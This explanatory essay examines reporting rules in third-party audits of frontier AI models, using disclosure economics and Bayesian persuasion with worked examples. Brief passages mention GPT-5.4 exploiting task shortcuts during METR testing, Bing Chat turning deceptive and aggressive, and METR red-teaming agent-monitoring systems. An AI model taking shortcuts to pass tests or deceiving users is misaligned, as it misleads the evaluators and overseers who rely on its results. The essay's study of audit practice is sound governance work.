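# Commitment to Reporting Rules in Third-Party Audits of Frontier AI Models

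## What is a reporting protocol, and what does it mean to commit to one?

Companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models now often let outsiders examine those models. The outsiders may test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or whether it deceives the people who supervise it, and they sometimes read the company's internal safety documents. A reporting protocol is a set of rules that determines what the outside examiner reports, to whom and when, and who may change or stop the report. Committing to a protocol means binding oneself to it before anyone knows the results, so that departing from it later is impossible, punishable or at least visible.

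Few of these rules are public. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) found that, as of December 2025, outside assessments almost always ran under confidential contracts negotiated case by case, and that regulators and the public could rarely see the terms. So a reader who learns that an external team found no serious problem usually can't tell whether the team would have been free to report one.

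### The parties

The developer is the company that builds the model and controls access to it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples. An auditor, in the broad sense, is any outside person or organization that examines a developer's models, safeguards or practices, including the many who call themselves evaluators or assessors.

Brundage and colleagues put the field's specialised workforce at only a few hundred people. METR, a nonprofit, studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. Apollo Research focuses on deception by models, and SecureBio on biological risks. Governments have their own testers, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute, which reports more than 100 technical staff, and the smaller US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

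The readers of an audit don't all need the same document. A hospital or a ministry wants to know whether to buy the system, an insurer wants to price the risk, an investor wants to know what could go wrong with the company, and a regulator wants to know whether to step in. Members of the public bear some of the risk whether or not they use the model. Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the company's board and in some cases to regulators, and give the public a summary that the auditor attests is fair. Who receives which version is therefore part of the protocol, since a developer can truthfully say it reported a finding even if the board saw it in full and the public saw only two vague sentences.

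### An audit from start to finish

An audit begins with an agreement to take part, and the developer has most of the power over that agreement. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body of leading developers, describes its members engaging assessors at the times and depths they judge most useful. An auditor can turn down an audit but can't insist on one. Outsiders often don't know that talks are happening. METR (2026), describing how it protects confidential information, limits knowledge of which developer's unreleased model it is working on to the researchers directly involved, who use codenames. That is sensible security, but it also gives the developer the option of a silent exit, meaning that it could leave halfway through without the public ever learning that it had taken part, unless the two sides had agreed otherwise.

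Next the two sides settle scope and access. The Frontier Model Forum holds that assessors should get only the information they need, which protects trade secrets and model weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Brundage and colleagues report that in practice most auditors can only send the model inputs and read its outputs, and that they rarely get an unreleased model more than a few weeks before launch. These choices limit what the report can contain before any testing starts, because an auditor whose scope excludes cyberattacks, for example, will have no findings about them to publish or suppress.

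During testing, the auditor makes most of the decisions and has considerable room for judgment. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives an example from METR's work on the model GPT-5.4. METR estimates a "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that an AI agent can complete with a given reliability. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that in some of its successes the model had exploited a shortcut instead of doing the task, and excluding those lowered the estimate to about 6 hours. The choice of token budget can also affect results. In the UK institute's cyber tests, raising the model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the small chunks of text that a model processes, improved performance by up to 59%.

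Nobody did anything wrong in either case. But an auditor that settles such questions after seeing the numbers, while the developer waits, can change the headline finding substantially without hiding any results. To protect against this, Brundage and colleagues recommend pre-registration, in which the auditor writes down its questions, metrics and success criteria before it has any results.

Who drafts the report varies. Auditors sometimes publish their own, but Brundage and colleagues found that results most commonly reach the public through system cards and related publications. A system card is the document a developer issues about a new model's behaviour and risks, so the developer chooses how the audit's results are worded, and some cards don't name the auditor.

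When the auditor writes its own report, the developer usually reads the draft. This is reasonable, since auditors get facts wrong and may not know which details would help an attacker or a competitor. The developer's power to act on its objections matters more than whether it sees the draft. Brundage and colleagues want companies to correct errors and add context, and want auditors to document the responses so that readers can see what the company disputed. An approval right gives the developer much more power, because it lets the developer stop publication. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) prints contract excerpts that require assessors to get OpenAI's written approval before they publish anything. OpenAI says it reviews for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the clause itself lists no grounds for refusal.

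Redaction is a narrower power that lets the developer have particular information removed while the rest is published. The auditor can limit the damage by including a redaction statement that tells readers whether it removed anything at the developer's request and whether the missing material mattered to its conclusions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concerns a risk report that Anthropic issued in February 2026, includes a passage on redaction decisions. It also discloses that METR read five passages that are missing from the public version of Anthropic's report.

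The timing of publication matters because a warning is more useful to customers before they adopt a model than three months later. OpenAI's contract excerpts treat a model's outputs as confidential if the model isn't yet available to the public on the proposed publication date. The developer sets the launch date, so it also influences when the auditor may publish those outputs.

A published report may need correcting because developers keep changing their models and documents. METR (2026) reviewed the February 11 version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6, then a revised version received on March 3. METR promised a further update if the public version changed in ways that materially affected its opinions. Brundage and colleagues want a more automatic rule, under which an audit's conclusions stop being treated as valid once the conditions they depend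 on no longer hold.

### Commitment, and three promises

Every audit has a reporting protocol, even if it is only "the developer will decide when it sees the draft", but not every audit commits the parties to one. Suppose a developer and an auditor agree in March that the auditor will publish its main finding within thirty days of finishing, whatever the finding is. If either of them can look at the results in May and drop the rule without penalty and without anyone noticing, they had only an intention in March. They would have been committed if dropping the rule were impossible (the results go straight to a third party who will publish them), expensive (the contract carries a penalty), or visible (both had announced the rule and the date, so readers would notice if the finding wasn't published on time).

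The effect of a reporting rule also depends on which parties it binds. An auditor's promise to publish everything means little if the developer has the right to approve what is published. Giving up that right is a smaller concession than it seems if the developer can still narrow the audit's scope or withdraw without public notice. Readers see the announced rule and the report, but not what happened in between. The credibility of the arrangement is the probability they assign to the report having followed the rule.

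People often blur three promises that a developer might make about audits: to be tested, to disclose the result, and to act on it.

A company's promise to be tested gives an auditor access, but doesn't by itself determine what the public will learn. The White House described one such promise in December 2026, when it said that six companies had agreed, under an accord signed that September, to hire outside auditors by the end of the month.

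A promise to act ties a result to a decision. Many developers, for example, have safety frameworks that require extra safeguards when a model crosses a certain capability threshold. A company can keep such a promise by finding a flaw and fixing it without telling anyone. Brundage and colleagues report that pre-deployment testing by the UK and US institutes found safety issues that developers addressed before release. The benefit of that testing didn't depend on outsiders reading about it.

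A reporting protocol contains a promise to disclose, not a promise to act. A developer could publish an alarming result, launch the model the same afternoon, and still keep that promise. Someone who cares only about safer models might reasonably prefer a promise to act, but customers, insurers and regulators make their own decisions and can't respond to results they don't hear about. Without disclosure, they also have little way of checking whether a developer has kept its other promises. For example, outside assessors recommended changes to OpenAI's risk tests for gpt-oss, a model whose weights it released publicly. OpenAI published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others, so readers could judge whether it had taken the advice seriously.

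### Why either side might depart from the rule

Problems with a strict reporting rule start when the results come in. Before the tests, both sides can sincerely want the rule, because the developer hopes for a good result and wants people to believe it, and the auditor's reputation depends on honest reports.

A developer may want to bury a bad result because it has a launch date to meet or customers who would take the finding badly. Brundage and colleagues point out that public reports of safety incidents can lead to media backlash, which gives developers a reason to obscure important information. But developers also have legitimate reasons to withhold details that would help an attacker or reveal trade secrets. Outsiders can't tell an honest redaction from a self-serving one, which makes the practice hard to police. Brundage and colleagues accept the legitimate reasons but judge that they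 fall far short of explaining how little developers publish.

The auditor's motive is its need for the next model. Developers decide who gets early access, so an auditor that embarrasses one of them may find itself locked out of the following release. Removing money from the relationship helps only partly. OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors, says that no payment depends on the results, and notes that some decline the money. METR accepts no funding from AI companies and lives mainly on donations, but it does use free tokens and access that the companies provide, and an auditor of unreleased models can't do much without access. (Donors could in principle pull an auditor the other way, toward alarming findings. Brundage and colleagues worry about softening.)

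It is unclear how often auditors give in to this pressure. Brundage and colleagues write that assessors "may face" it, arguing from incentives rather than recorded cases, though several of the co-authors work at METR and Apollo Research and know the assessor's position first-hand. Good evidence would be hard to get, because an auditor that expects an objection can leave out the awkward sentence before the developer sees the draft, and then there is no redaction to disclose.

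### The starting point

The early tests of GPT-4 and Claude had no reporting rule that outsiders could rely on. METR, which began as ARC Evals, a team inside the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, examined versions of both models. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, a 2024 post METR wrote after some people mistook this work for auditing, describes it as informal pilots of what an audit might involve, or as research collaborations.

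The post gives several reasons. METR did all the work under non-disclosure agreements and had neither a right nor a responsibility to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. Nobody formally expected the findings to inform the decision to deploy. The access was also too limited for a proper evaluation. The team could not fine-tune GPT-4 (train it further for particular tasks) and never had the version that OpenAI released. METR said it did not yet have formal arrangements with guaranteed access but would welcome them.

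METR's role has grown a great deal since then. By early November 2026, its list of publications included five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and pre-deployment evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Its staff had also spent three weeks at a time attacking the systems each company uses to monitor its own AI agents. The agreements behind the 2026 work allowed METR to publish under its own name, which the early non-disclosure agreements had given it no right to do.

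## What can readers learn from a report when nobody is bound?

If neither the auditor nor the developer has committed to a reporting rule, they decide whether to publish, and what to include, after they have seen the results. Readers then have to judge how much weight to give a favourable report, or what to infer if no report appears. Economists have studied this situation since the early 1980s, mostly with sellers and buyers in place of developers and readers. How much readers learn depends largely on whether they can check what they read and whether they know that there was a result to publish.

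### When readers cannot check

Economists use the term "cheap talk" for statements that are free to make and that nobody can check. Suppose a developer always gains when readers think its model is safer, and readers trust "rigorously tested and found safe" more than "tested". Every developer will then use the longer phrase, whatever its tests found, and sensible readers will stop paying attention to it. Better wording doesn't help, because developers with bad results would also use any wording that reassured readers.

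Readers can learn more from a report if they and its writer want roughly the same thing. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed a better-informed sender and a receiver who acts on the sender's message. They showed that the sender in effect reports only which of several intervals the truth lies in.

For example, suppose a model's true safety score is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the sender wants readers to believe a number exactly 0.1 above the truth. Precise numbers won't work because the sender would add 0.1, readers would learn to subtract it, and the sender would then add more. But two words can work, "low" for scores under 0.3 and "high" for the rest. Readers who hear "low" estimate 0.15, the middle of that range, and readers who hear "high" estimate 0.65. A sender with a score of exactly 0.3 wants them to believe 0.4, which is equally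 far from both estimates, so it has no reason to prefer either word. Senders with lower scores prefer "low", and senders with higher scores prefer "high". If the sender wanted to exaggerate by 0.25 or more, readers could learn nothing even from a two-word report.

Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare describe two extreme cases. A sender who wants exactly what the receiver wants can reveal everything. If their interests are directly opposed, the receiver does no better than if the message were meaningless.

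Auditors, who depend on developers for access, are probably somewhere in the middle. On this theory, such an auditor will be vague but needn't lie, and "no serious concerns" may be the most precise statement readers could believe from it.

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes two standard assumptions, that people can lie freely (cheap talk) and that they can withhold information but not lie, as the extremes of a continuum. An audit report falls between them. Readers usually can't rerun tests on an unreleased model, but an auditor that signs a false report risks its reputation, and a developer that misquotes a named auditor can expect a public correction. A signed report is therefore much easier to suppress than to fake.

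### When readers can check, and know there is something to see

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, assumed that a seller can keep quiet but can't lie. This is reasonable when others can check the seller's claim. In one of his examples, a dealer can guarantee a diamond's weight because anyone can weigh it. In another, a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world can't be checked, because nobody has settled what "best" means. "Serious risk" in an audit report has the same problem unless the auditor defined it beforehand.

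Grossman's main example is a box of apples. Buyers can see that the box holds at most 100 apples, and they know the seller has counted them. If the seller says nothing, a buyer can conclude that the box is empty, since a seller with three apples could truthfully have said "at least three" and charged more. If the seller says "at least six", there are exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven". The seller can't gain by being vague, so he might as well give the exact number.

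The same reasoning applies to an audit. Suppose everyone knows that an audit took place and produced a score between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the developer chooses whether to publish it. Readers might at first assume that a silent developer has the average score, 0.5. Every developer with a score above 0.5 will then publish. Only scores below 0.5 stay hidden, so readers should lower their estimate for a silent developer to 0.25. Now developers with scores between 0.25 and 0.5 gain by publishing, the estimate drops to 0.125, and so on, until only a developer that scored zero has no reason to publish. Economists call this unravelling.

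Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) proves a similar result without going through the rounds. A salesman has several pieces of data about a product and can report or conceal each one. He can always show everything, so he will never choose a report that makes the buyer think worse of the product than the full data would. The buyer therefore never underrates a product. If she understands the salesman's strategy, she is also right on average, so she never overrates one either, because she would have to underrate others to balance it. Milgrom describes her attitude as extreme skepticism, meaning that she assumes whatever the salesman withholds is as bad as it could be.

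Taken literally, this would make an approval right harmless. The developer could block any report, and readers would still learn the result, because blocking it would look as bad as the worst possible finding. But Milgrom himself noted that the argument relies on a buyer who can check the product data and also, in effect, the statement "I have reported everything I know". Readers of AI audits usually can't check that statement.

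### When readers don't know whether a result exists

In February 2023 Microsoft announced Bing Chat, an AI assistant for browsing the web, and users found that it sometimes became deceptive or openly aggressive. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) notes that Microsoft never published a public report on the incident. Outsiders can't tell from this silence whether Microsoft had a damaging analysis or no analysis to publish.

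Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why company managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without harming the business. One of his explanations is that investors don't know whether the manager has the information. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, developed this idea. When a manager is silent, investors can't tell whether he has bad news or no news, so managers with bad news can stay silent and only some of the information is disclosed.

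To see how much developers can hide, let q be the probability that a developer was audited. Readers know q but not whether this particular developer was audited. Scores are again equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1, and an audited developer publishes its score only if it is above some threshold t.

There are two ways for a developer to end up silent. With probability 1 − q it had no audit, and its expected score is the general average, 1/2. With probability qt it had an audit and scored below t, and its expected score is t/2. Readers don't know which is the case, so they weight the two by their probabilities. Their estimate of a silent developer is

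[(1 − q) × 1/2 + qt × t/2] / [(1 − q) + qt].

A developer that scored exactly t must gain equally from publishing and from staying silent. If it strictly preferred one of them, developers with scores just above or just below t would prefer it too, and t wouldn't be the threshold. *The Kind of Silence* (2022), which studies how managers build a reputation for disclosure, derives its threshold from the same condition. Publishing earns this developer an estimate of t, so t must equal the estimate above. Multiplying out gives

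qt² + 2(1 − q)t − (1 − q) = 0,

and the positive solution is

t = √(1 − q) / (1 + √(1 − q)).

| Probability that an audit took place (q) | Threshold (t) | Chance that a developer stays silent | Chance that a silent developer is hiding a score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |
| 1 | 0 | 0% | – |

Because scores are spread evenly, t is also the share of audited developers that hide their results. If readers think there is a 50% chance that a developer was audited, 41% of audited developers say nothing, and readers estimate the score of every silent developer at 0.41, whether or not it was audited. This greatly helps an audited developer that scored 0.05, but it hurts an unaudited developer whose model would have scored 0.8, because it can't prove that it has no result to hide.

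Even when readers are 99% sure that an audit took place, the worst 9% of results stay hidden. The threshold for disclosure depends on the square root of the remaining doubt, so cutting the doubt tenfold, from 10% to 1%, cuts the hidden share by less than a factor of three.

Jung and Kwon also found that outsiders can sometimes catch a manager who has been withholding information. If investors learn bad news from another source, the manager may release information showing that things aren't as bad as they fear. In the example with q at 0.5, a developer with a score of 0.3 stays silent. Suppose an unexpected incident then convinces everyone that the true score can't be above 0.5. This halves the range of possible scores, so the threshold also halves, to about 0.21, and the developer publishes its 0.3. If the audit is dated before the incident, readers can see that the developer had withheld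 the result.

### What announcing an audit can do

In this example, readers can learn everything without any rule about what the report contains, as long as they are certain that an audit took place. If a developer announces in March that an auditor will test its model in May, and the audit goes ahead, q is 1 and readers can infer a bad result from silence in June. A binding promise to take part can therefore give readers much of the information that a promise to publish would, even if the developer keeps its approval right. The companies that told the White House they would hire outside auditors have taken a step toward such a promise, but readers would also need to know which models the auditors test, and when.

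The announcement has to come before the results, and it can't be optional. Dahm, González and Porteiro (2009), in *Trials, Tricks and Transparency*, modelled drug companies that decide whether to run a clinical trial and then whether to publish its result. They found that a voluntary registry of trials has no effect. If doctors expected companies to run only registered trials, a company could run an unregistered one and publish the result if it was good. If the result was bad, the company could say nothing, and doctors would assume there had been no trial. A developer that can leave an audit silently, as METR's confidentiality allows, has much the same option after the audit has begun.

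A compulsory registry removes that option, but in Dahm and colleagues' model it still doesn't end selective reporting, because a trial can be inconclusive. Say a drug has an even chance of being as good as its rivals, and a trial gives a clear answer 80% of the time. If a company registers a trial and then publishes nothing, doctors who reason correctly will put the chance that the drug is good at about 17%. That is far below 50%, but a company with a negative result prefers it to the zero it would get by publishing. The remedy in the model is to add a results database, in which a company can prove that its trial was inconclusive. Companies with inconclusive trials use it, so silence can then only mean a negative result. (Registration has a cost, since some companies respond by running no trial.)

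AI audits can easily be inconclusive. METR had limited access in its early work on GPT-4, which would have given a developer a plausible excuse for publishing nothing. So it helps if the auditor can publish that it ran out of time or lacked the access it needed, even if it has nothing else to report.

Readers also need to know how much evidence there is. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) considers a trader who can leave out the early part of their trading record. Investors don't know how long the record is, so a trader with poor early returns can pass for one who started later. A developer could similarly report results from the last two versions of a model and omit the four before them.

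A developer may also have many good results but room to quote only a few. In a variant of Milgrom's model, the buyer can take in only a limited number of observations, and the salesman reports the most favourable ones. The buyer isn't fooled, because she assumes the rest are no better than the worst one she has seen, but she doesn't learn their actual values. Announcing a list of the planned tests removes doubt about how many there were, but it doesn't give readers more time to read the results.

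Developers may also have an innocent reason to stay silent when everyone knows an audit took place. If there is a 10% chance that security concerns prevent publication, regardless of the score, the arithmetic is the same as with a 10% chance that no audit took place, and developers withhold the worst 24% of publishable results. In practice, security concerns are probably more common for more dangerous models, so readers should take silence as somewhat worse news. But a developer that promises only to take part in an audit can still use security concerns as an excuse for silence, and a promise to publish at least the main conclusion would remove most of that excuse.

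### Costs, thresholds and credulous readers

The unravelling argument also assumes that publishing is free, that readers know what the developer wants, that they respond to every small difference in the evidence, and that they draw the right conclusion from silence.

Publishing often harms the developer, for instance because competitors learn something. If everyone knows about the audit but publishing harms the developer as much as a drop of 0.1 in readers' estimate, the publication threshold t solves t − 0.1 = t/2, and the worst 20% of results stay hidden. This standard result may not hold if readers understand reports imperfectly. *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) showed that companies may then disclose everything despite a small harm, because a company with a weak result can hope that readers will mistake it for a stronger one. When the harm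 is larger, the paper's model usually has two equilibria, and in the one with more disclosure, increasing the harm leads companies to disclose more. So evidence that publishing would harm a developer doesn't establish that it would publish less.

Developers also face less pressure to be precise when readers have only a few options, such as buying or not buying. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) studies this case. Suppose a hospital will adopt a model only if it expects a score of at least 0.7. A developer can truthfully announce that its score is "at least 0.4". Scores from 0.4 to 1 average 0.7, so the hospital adopts. Developers with scores above 0.7 don't need to say more to make the sale, and developers between 0.4 and 0.7 make a sale that they would have lost by publishing the exact number. The developer does as well here as if it had committed in advance to the best possible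 pass mark, which is the kind of problem studied in Bayesian persuasion. Many real decisions about AI models are of this kind, so a true pass mark can leave out what the buyer most needs to know.

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested how sceptical people are about silence with a simple game in which one participant chose whether to reveal private information and another had to act on what they saw. They also asked both sides what they believed. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and how much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to react. Their expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers weren't sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback, so the senders who kept quiet weren't simply making a mistake.

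Even a minority of credulous readers can stop the unravelling. Suppose everyone knows that the audit took place, but a quarter of readers take silence to mean an average score of 0.5, while the rest reason correctly. If the developer cares about the average estimate across all readers, the threshold solves

t = 3/4 × t/2 + 1/4 × 1/2,

which gives t = 0.2. The worst fifth of results stay hidden, although nobody doubts that they exist. The sceptical readers estimate a silent developer at 0.1, which is right on average, and the credulous ones are off by 0.4. If half of the readers are credulous, the worst third of results stay hidden.

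Professional readers with money at stake, such as an insurer reading a system card, may well do better than the participants did in a laboratory game. But the participants needed repeated feedback to do well, and readers of AI audits get very little. Developers release only a few major models a year, and if a developer withholds a result, readers may never find out what they should have concluded from the omission.

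## How much more does a report tell when its rule is fixed in advance?

Without a reporting rule fixed in advance, readers learn almost nothing from a favourable report they can't check. A binding rule can make the report more informative, but how much readers gain depends on the rule, and a developer that writes its own rule can keep most of the benefit.

Economists call the theory of such rules Bayesian persuasion. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) introduce it in *Bayesian Persuasion* with the example of a prosecutor and a judge. The judge thinks that 30% of defendants are guilty, and convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He can't hide or distort what his investigation finds, but he chooses whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to run, and what to ask an expert. With a perfect investigation, the judge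 would convict only the guilty 30%. The prosecutor gets more convictions from an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven of the innocent ones. The judge then convicts 60% of defendants, even though she knows that only 30% are guilty and knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation.

### A binding rule that leaves the customer no better off

Suppose everyone thinks there is a 60% chance that a new AI model is safe enough for a hospital. The hospital gains 1 if it buys a safe model and loses 4 if it buys an unsafe one. If it thinks the model is safe with probability p, it expects to gain p − 4(1 − p) from buying, which is positive only when p is above 0.8. At 0.6 it expects to lose 1, so it doesn't buy. The developer wants the sale whether or not the model is safe.

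If nobody can check the developer's claims, they are cheap talk, and there will be no sale.

Now let the developer bind itself to a rule before the tests begin. It could promise to pass every safe model and fail every unsafe one. The hospital would then buy 60% of the time and gain 0.6 on average. But the developer can sell more than that by passing every safe model and also some share x of the unsafe ones. After a pass, the hospital's confidence is

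0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4x).

This equals 0.8 when x is 0.375. So the developer passes all the safe models and 37.5% of the unsafe ones, or 75% of all models, and the hospital buys every time it sees a pass. On average it gains 0.6 × 1 from the safe models and loses 0.15 × 4 from the unsafe ones, for a total of zero. The hospital is no better off than with no report, although it knows the rule and the developer has followed it exactly.

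No rule could produce more sales than this one. A report can raise or lower the hospital's confidence, but its average confidence across all possible reports must equal the 0.6 it started with. If the hospital buys only when its confidence is at least 0.8, it can buy at most 0.6/0.8, or 75%, of the time.

Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the sender's best rule generally has two features of this example. When the reader does what the sender likes least, she is certain that she is right: a failed model is definitely unsafe. And when the report leaves her uncertain, she is indifferent between two actions. If the hospital strictly preferred to buy after a pass, the developer could have passed a few more unsafe models and still made the sale. (They assume that an indifferent reader does what the sender wants. Little depends on this here, since a developer that passed 37% of unsafe models instead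 of 37.5% would give the hospital a small positive reason to buy.)

Instead of tossing a coin over each unsafe model, a real developer would get the same result by commissioning an audit that catches only 62.5% of unsafe models and honestly publishing everything it found. In this theory, choosing the tests and choosing what to report are a single choice, as they are for the prosecutor. A developer can therefore promise to publish every finding and still have a lax rule, because it chose the auditor's scope, access and time beforehand. So who writes the rule matters as much as whether it binds. In the example, the hospital gets 0 both without a binding rule and with the developer's binding rule, but 0.6 with a binding rule of full disclosure.

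### When the developer's own rule is a good one

The hospital's zero is a worst case, and it partly reflects the hospital's tolerance for risk. A customer that loses 19 from an unsafe model needs 95% confidence, so the developer can pass only about 8% of unsafe models. If the customer needed only 70% confidence, the developer could pass 64% of them. More generally, Kamenica and Gentzkow note that bringing the two sides' interests closer together can reduce how much the sender reveals, contrary to earlier work on communication.

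Each of these customers still gains nothing when it is alone in the market. The result changes when the hospital and the stricter customer read the same public report. If the developer writes the rule for the hospital, it loses the stricter customer. If it writes the rule for the stricter customer, fewer models pass (63% instead of 75%), but both customers buy. The second rule sells more if strict customers make up more than about 16% of the market. Under that rule, the hospital gains 0.47 on average, most of the value of full disclosure, because the report also has to convince the stricter customer.

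How much a developer prefers to disclose also depends on how its revenue varies with the market's confidence. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the sender prefers full disclosure if its payoff is convex in the reader's belief, meaning that each extra point of confidence is worth more than the last, and prefers to disclose nothing if the payoff is concave. Suppose the market is 0.6 confident that a model is safe, and the developer's revenue is the square of that confidence. With no report it earns 0.36. With full disclosure it earns 1 for a safe model and 0 for an unsafe one, an average of 0.6, so it would commit to publishing everything. If its revenue is instead the square root of confidence, it earns 0.77 with no report and still averages 0.6 with full disclosure, so it would commit to publishing nothing. It therefore helps to know what a developer earns from a little more confidence, and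 from near-certainty, before worrying about its rule.

### Rules written by a certifier

Letting an outsider choose the reporting rule helps only if the outsider wants readers to learn something. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) studies certifiers that learn a product's quality and choose what to tell buyers. Under certain conditions, a certifier with no competitors does best by revealing only whether quality exceeds a minimal standard, and it still captures a large share of the value of the trade.

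In a simple version of the argument, developers' scores are evenly spread from 0 to 1, and buyers pay the score they expect. A single certifier sells a certificate to any developer with a score of at least 0, which includes all of them, and charges slightly under 0.5. Buyers pay 0.5 for a certified model. They assume that a model without a certificate is worthless, because any developer with a decent model would have bought one. Even a developer with a score of 0.9 therefore has to buy a certificate. The certifier collects nearly the whole value of the market, and buyers learn nothing. If some models had negative value, the certifier would have to screen those out, which is the reason for the minimal standard.

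*Opacity and honest certification* (2013) points out that bribery doesn't change the result, because there is no reason to bribe a certifier whose certificate reveals nothing. But the paper also notes that when producers choose the quality of their products, the certifier has to reveal more, or producers would have no reason to invest in quality. *Strategic certification and provision of quality* analyses that case and finds that a certifier raises quality, though not to the level it would reach if buyers knew everything.

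Real certifiers often publish little. *Coarse Grades* gives the example of Underwriters Laboratory, which awards pass/fail labels and typically keeps exact test results confidential. The paper also compares two American energy labels. The voluntary Energy Star label shows only that an appliance has met a standard, while the mandatory EnergyGuide label gives the appliance's expected energy use and cost.

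AI auditors don't fit the model exactly, since some, like METR, have no certificate fee to maximise. But an auditor that wants many developers to take part has a similar reason to offer a verdict that nearly all of them would accept. Lizzeri also shows that competition among certifiers can lead to full revelation, which is an argument for having more auditors. The argument is weaker if auditors don't stick to their announced rules, because they might then compete for access by relaxing them.

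### When the rule might not hold

So far, the report has always followed the rule. *Bayesian persuasion under partial commitment* (Min, 2021) and *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) study what happens when it does so only with some probability. In Lipnowski and colleagues' model, a sender announces an "official reporting protocol", and the institution that writes the report follows it with probability χ (the Greek letter chi). Otherwise, the sender learns the truth and picks the message itself. Readers see the message but can't tell whether the protocol or the sender determined it. For readers who know χ, it is the report's credibility.

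Take the hospital again, and suppose that the announced rule is completely honest. When the developer interferes, it always says "safe". A "safe" report therefore comes from every safe model and from a fraction 1 − χ of the unsafe ones, and the hospital's confidence on reading it is

0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4(1 − χ)).

This reaches 0.8 only if χ is at least 0.625. Below that, a report persuades nobody, even under a perfectly honest rule. Above it, the hospital's average gain is 0.6 − 4 × 0.4(1 − χ), which simplifies to 1.6χ − 1.

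| Credibility (χ) | Confidence after "safe" under an honest rule | Hospital's average gain under an honest rule | Share of unsafe models the developer's own best rule would pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0.60 | 37.5% |
| 0.9 | 94% | 0.44 | 31% |
| 0.8 | 88% | 0.28 | 22% |
| 0.7 | 83% | 0.12 | 11% |
| 0.625 | 80% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.6 | 79% | 0 (no sale) | no rule works |

A 10% chance of interference reduces the report's value to the hospital by more than a quarter, because the hospital loses four times as much from a mistaken purchase as it gains from a good one.

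The last column is for a developer that writes its own rule. As its credibility falls, it has to announce a stricter rule to make up for the unsafe models it will pass when it interferes. The two effects cancel out, so it still sells 75% of the time and the hospital still gains nothing. Once credibility falls just below 0.625, sales drop from 75% to zero. Lipnowski and colleagues call such a drop a collapse of trust. They show that any setting where commitment is worth something to the sender has some starting belief and some level of credibility at which this happens.

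Collapses rarely happen just below full credibility, so slight doubt about a well-trusted auditor usually does the sender little harm. But Lipnowski and colleagues assumed that the sender can get readers to settle on the interpretation it likes best. *Perfect Bayesian Persuasion* (2024) drops that assumption and shows that the sender's gain then survives slight doubt only when a fully credible sender wouldn't have needed the favourable interpretation.

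A developer that has to follow an honest rule would like that rule to be just credible enough for the hospital to believe a "safe" report. With full credibility it sells 60% of the time. With a credibility of 0.625 it sells 75% of the time, because it can pass off some unsafe models as safe and still be believed. In Min's model, by contrast, the sender chooses the rule, and a higher chance of being committed never hurts the sender. Min also found that, for Crawford and Sobel's exaggerating sender, some chance of commitment makes both sides strictly better off than none. So developers may well want credibility for rules they wrote and some slack in rules that others wrote for them.

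Readers lose so much in this example because they can't see when the developer has interfered. If they could, the same 10% rate of interference would do less harm. When the developer interferes equally often with safe and unsafe models, the hospital can ignore those reports and trust the other 90%, for an average gain of 0.54 instead of the 0.44 it gets when interference is hidden. When the developer interferes only with bad results, the hospital can infer a bad result from the interference and gets the full 0.6. At a credibility of 0.6, where hidden interference makes the report worthless, visible interference still leaves the hospital an average gain of at least 0.36. A redaction statement is an attempt to make interference visible to readers.

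Lower credibility can occasionally help readers. In an example from Lipnowski and colleagues, a head of state wants a firm to invest as much as possible and commissions a report on the economy from the central bank. The economy is equally likely to be good or bad. The firm will invest heavily if it is at least 75% confident that the economy is good, a little if it is between 25% and 75% confident, and otherwise not at all. If the bank always follows its protocol, the leader commissions a vague report that moves the firm's confidence to either 75% or 25%, and the firm expects a profit of 1/4, the same as with no report. If the bank follows the protocol only two-thirds of the time, good news from a vague report would no longer convince the firm to invest heavily, so the leader commissions a fully honest one, and the firm's expected profit rises to 1/3. With any less credibility, no report can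 convince the firm to invest heavily, and its expected profit falls back to 1/4.

The hospital never benefits in this way because the developer's best rule already gives it all the bad news there is, in that a fail always means unsafe. The firm benefits because the leader had been hiding some bad news and had to reveal it to make the good news believable. A hospital that could also choose a small pilot would be more like the firm. In both cases the benefit comes only within a limited range, and only if the sender responds to doubt by announcing a better rule.

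### When outsiders see only the pass rate

Readers often can't watch an auditor apply its rule, but they may be able to see how often it gives a pass or a fail. In *Credible Persuasion*, Lin and Liu (2022) studied how far seeing these frequencies is enough to hold the sender, here the auditor, to its rule. They call a rule credible if the sender can't gain by secretly changing which cases pass and which fail while keeping the total number of each the same.

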